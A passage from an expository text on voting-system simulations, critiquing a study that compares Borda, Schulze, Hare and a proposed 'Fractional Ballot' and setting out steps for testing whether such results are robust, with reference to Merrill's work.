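Borda, score voting and Schulze agreed on the winner in the skewed and dominant-party electorates, as they had in the one-peak electorate. Their winner was 0.042 from that point in the skewed electorate and 0.096 from it in the dominant-party one. In the two-cluster electorate, approval, like plurality, the runoff and Hare, failed to elect the central candidate. In the fragmented electorate, even the best standard system elected a candidate 0.134 away.

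Hare did very well in an electorate with a dominant left-wing party, where the Hare winner was only 0.013 from the target. Mukherjee attributes this to the party's candidates happening to closely surround the target. Results that favour other rules may also depend on where the candidates were placed, because every scenario uses a single hand-made set of candidates.

Mukherjee checked stability by drawing 2,000 new voters 200 times for each scenario, and reports that the ranking of systems was stable in every trial. The candidates' positions did not change, so the check covers only chance variation among voters. Even so, the result is surprising for the two-cluster electorate, where the stated settings give the central candidate a lead of less than two percentage points over their closest rival. If the program assigns each voter to a cluster at random, the central candidate should lose to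 that rival in more than a fifth of the samples, and Schulze would then elect someone else.

The hypothetical system, called the Fractional Ballot, spreads each voter's influence across the candidates, with more going to nearer ones. One version came closest to the target in six of the eight scenarios. But the program scores the system by the weighted average of the candidates' positions, even in the version that elects one person, while the other single-winner rules are limited to positions that candidates actually hold. Scoring the single-winner version by its elected candidate would make the comparison fair.

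### Testing whether a result is robust

A robustness test starts with a baseline for which the researcher has written down every assumption: the numbers of voters and candidates, the generating model, how ratings become ballots, which candidate counts as best, and what happens after a tie. From there:

1. **Change one assumption at a time.** Where possible, keep the same voters and candidates. If a quality term goes into electorates that the program has already generated, any change in the result comes from that term and not from a new random sample. When the number of candidates changes, check that other features, such as the level of disagreement, haven't changed with it.
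2. **Redraw the candidates as well as the voters.** Thousands of electorates facing the same five candidates are still a test of only one set of candidates.
3. **Report every model.** An average over six models hides a reversal in one of them. It also depends on which models the researcher included, and several may be close relatives.
4. **Record changes in order separately from changes in size.** For each pair of rules, note whether the leader changes and how far the gap moves. Between Merrill's random and narrow settings, none of the 21 pairs changes order by social utility efficiency, while four do by Condorcet efficiency. Yet Borda's lead over Hare in social utility efficiency grows from 13 points to 44. A correlation between two sets of scores mixes the two kinds of change together.

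A reversal in the ranking of two rules counts only if it is larger than chance would produce. If one rule leads another by 0.1 points under one model and trails it by 0.1 points under a second, the two rules are better described as tied under both models.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of assumptions. In Merrill's narrow settings, going from two issues to four raises plurality's social utility efficiency from 22% to 52% if the issues are uncorrelated, but only from −1% to 0% if they are correlated. A researcher who tested only correlated issues would conclude that the number of issues hardly matters. The assumptions with the largest effects therefore also need to be tested together.

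Merrill (1985), in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, shows how to compare rules across many settings without publishing hundreds of separate tables. Merrill varied the number of candidates, the number of dimensions, the correlations and the relative spread of candidates and voters, then fitted a regression that predicts how often each of six rules elects the Condorcet winner. Merrill then tested the regression's predictions on further variations of the spatial model. A large error in such a test means that the results depend on an assumption the original settings didn't cover.
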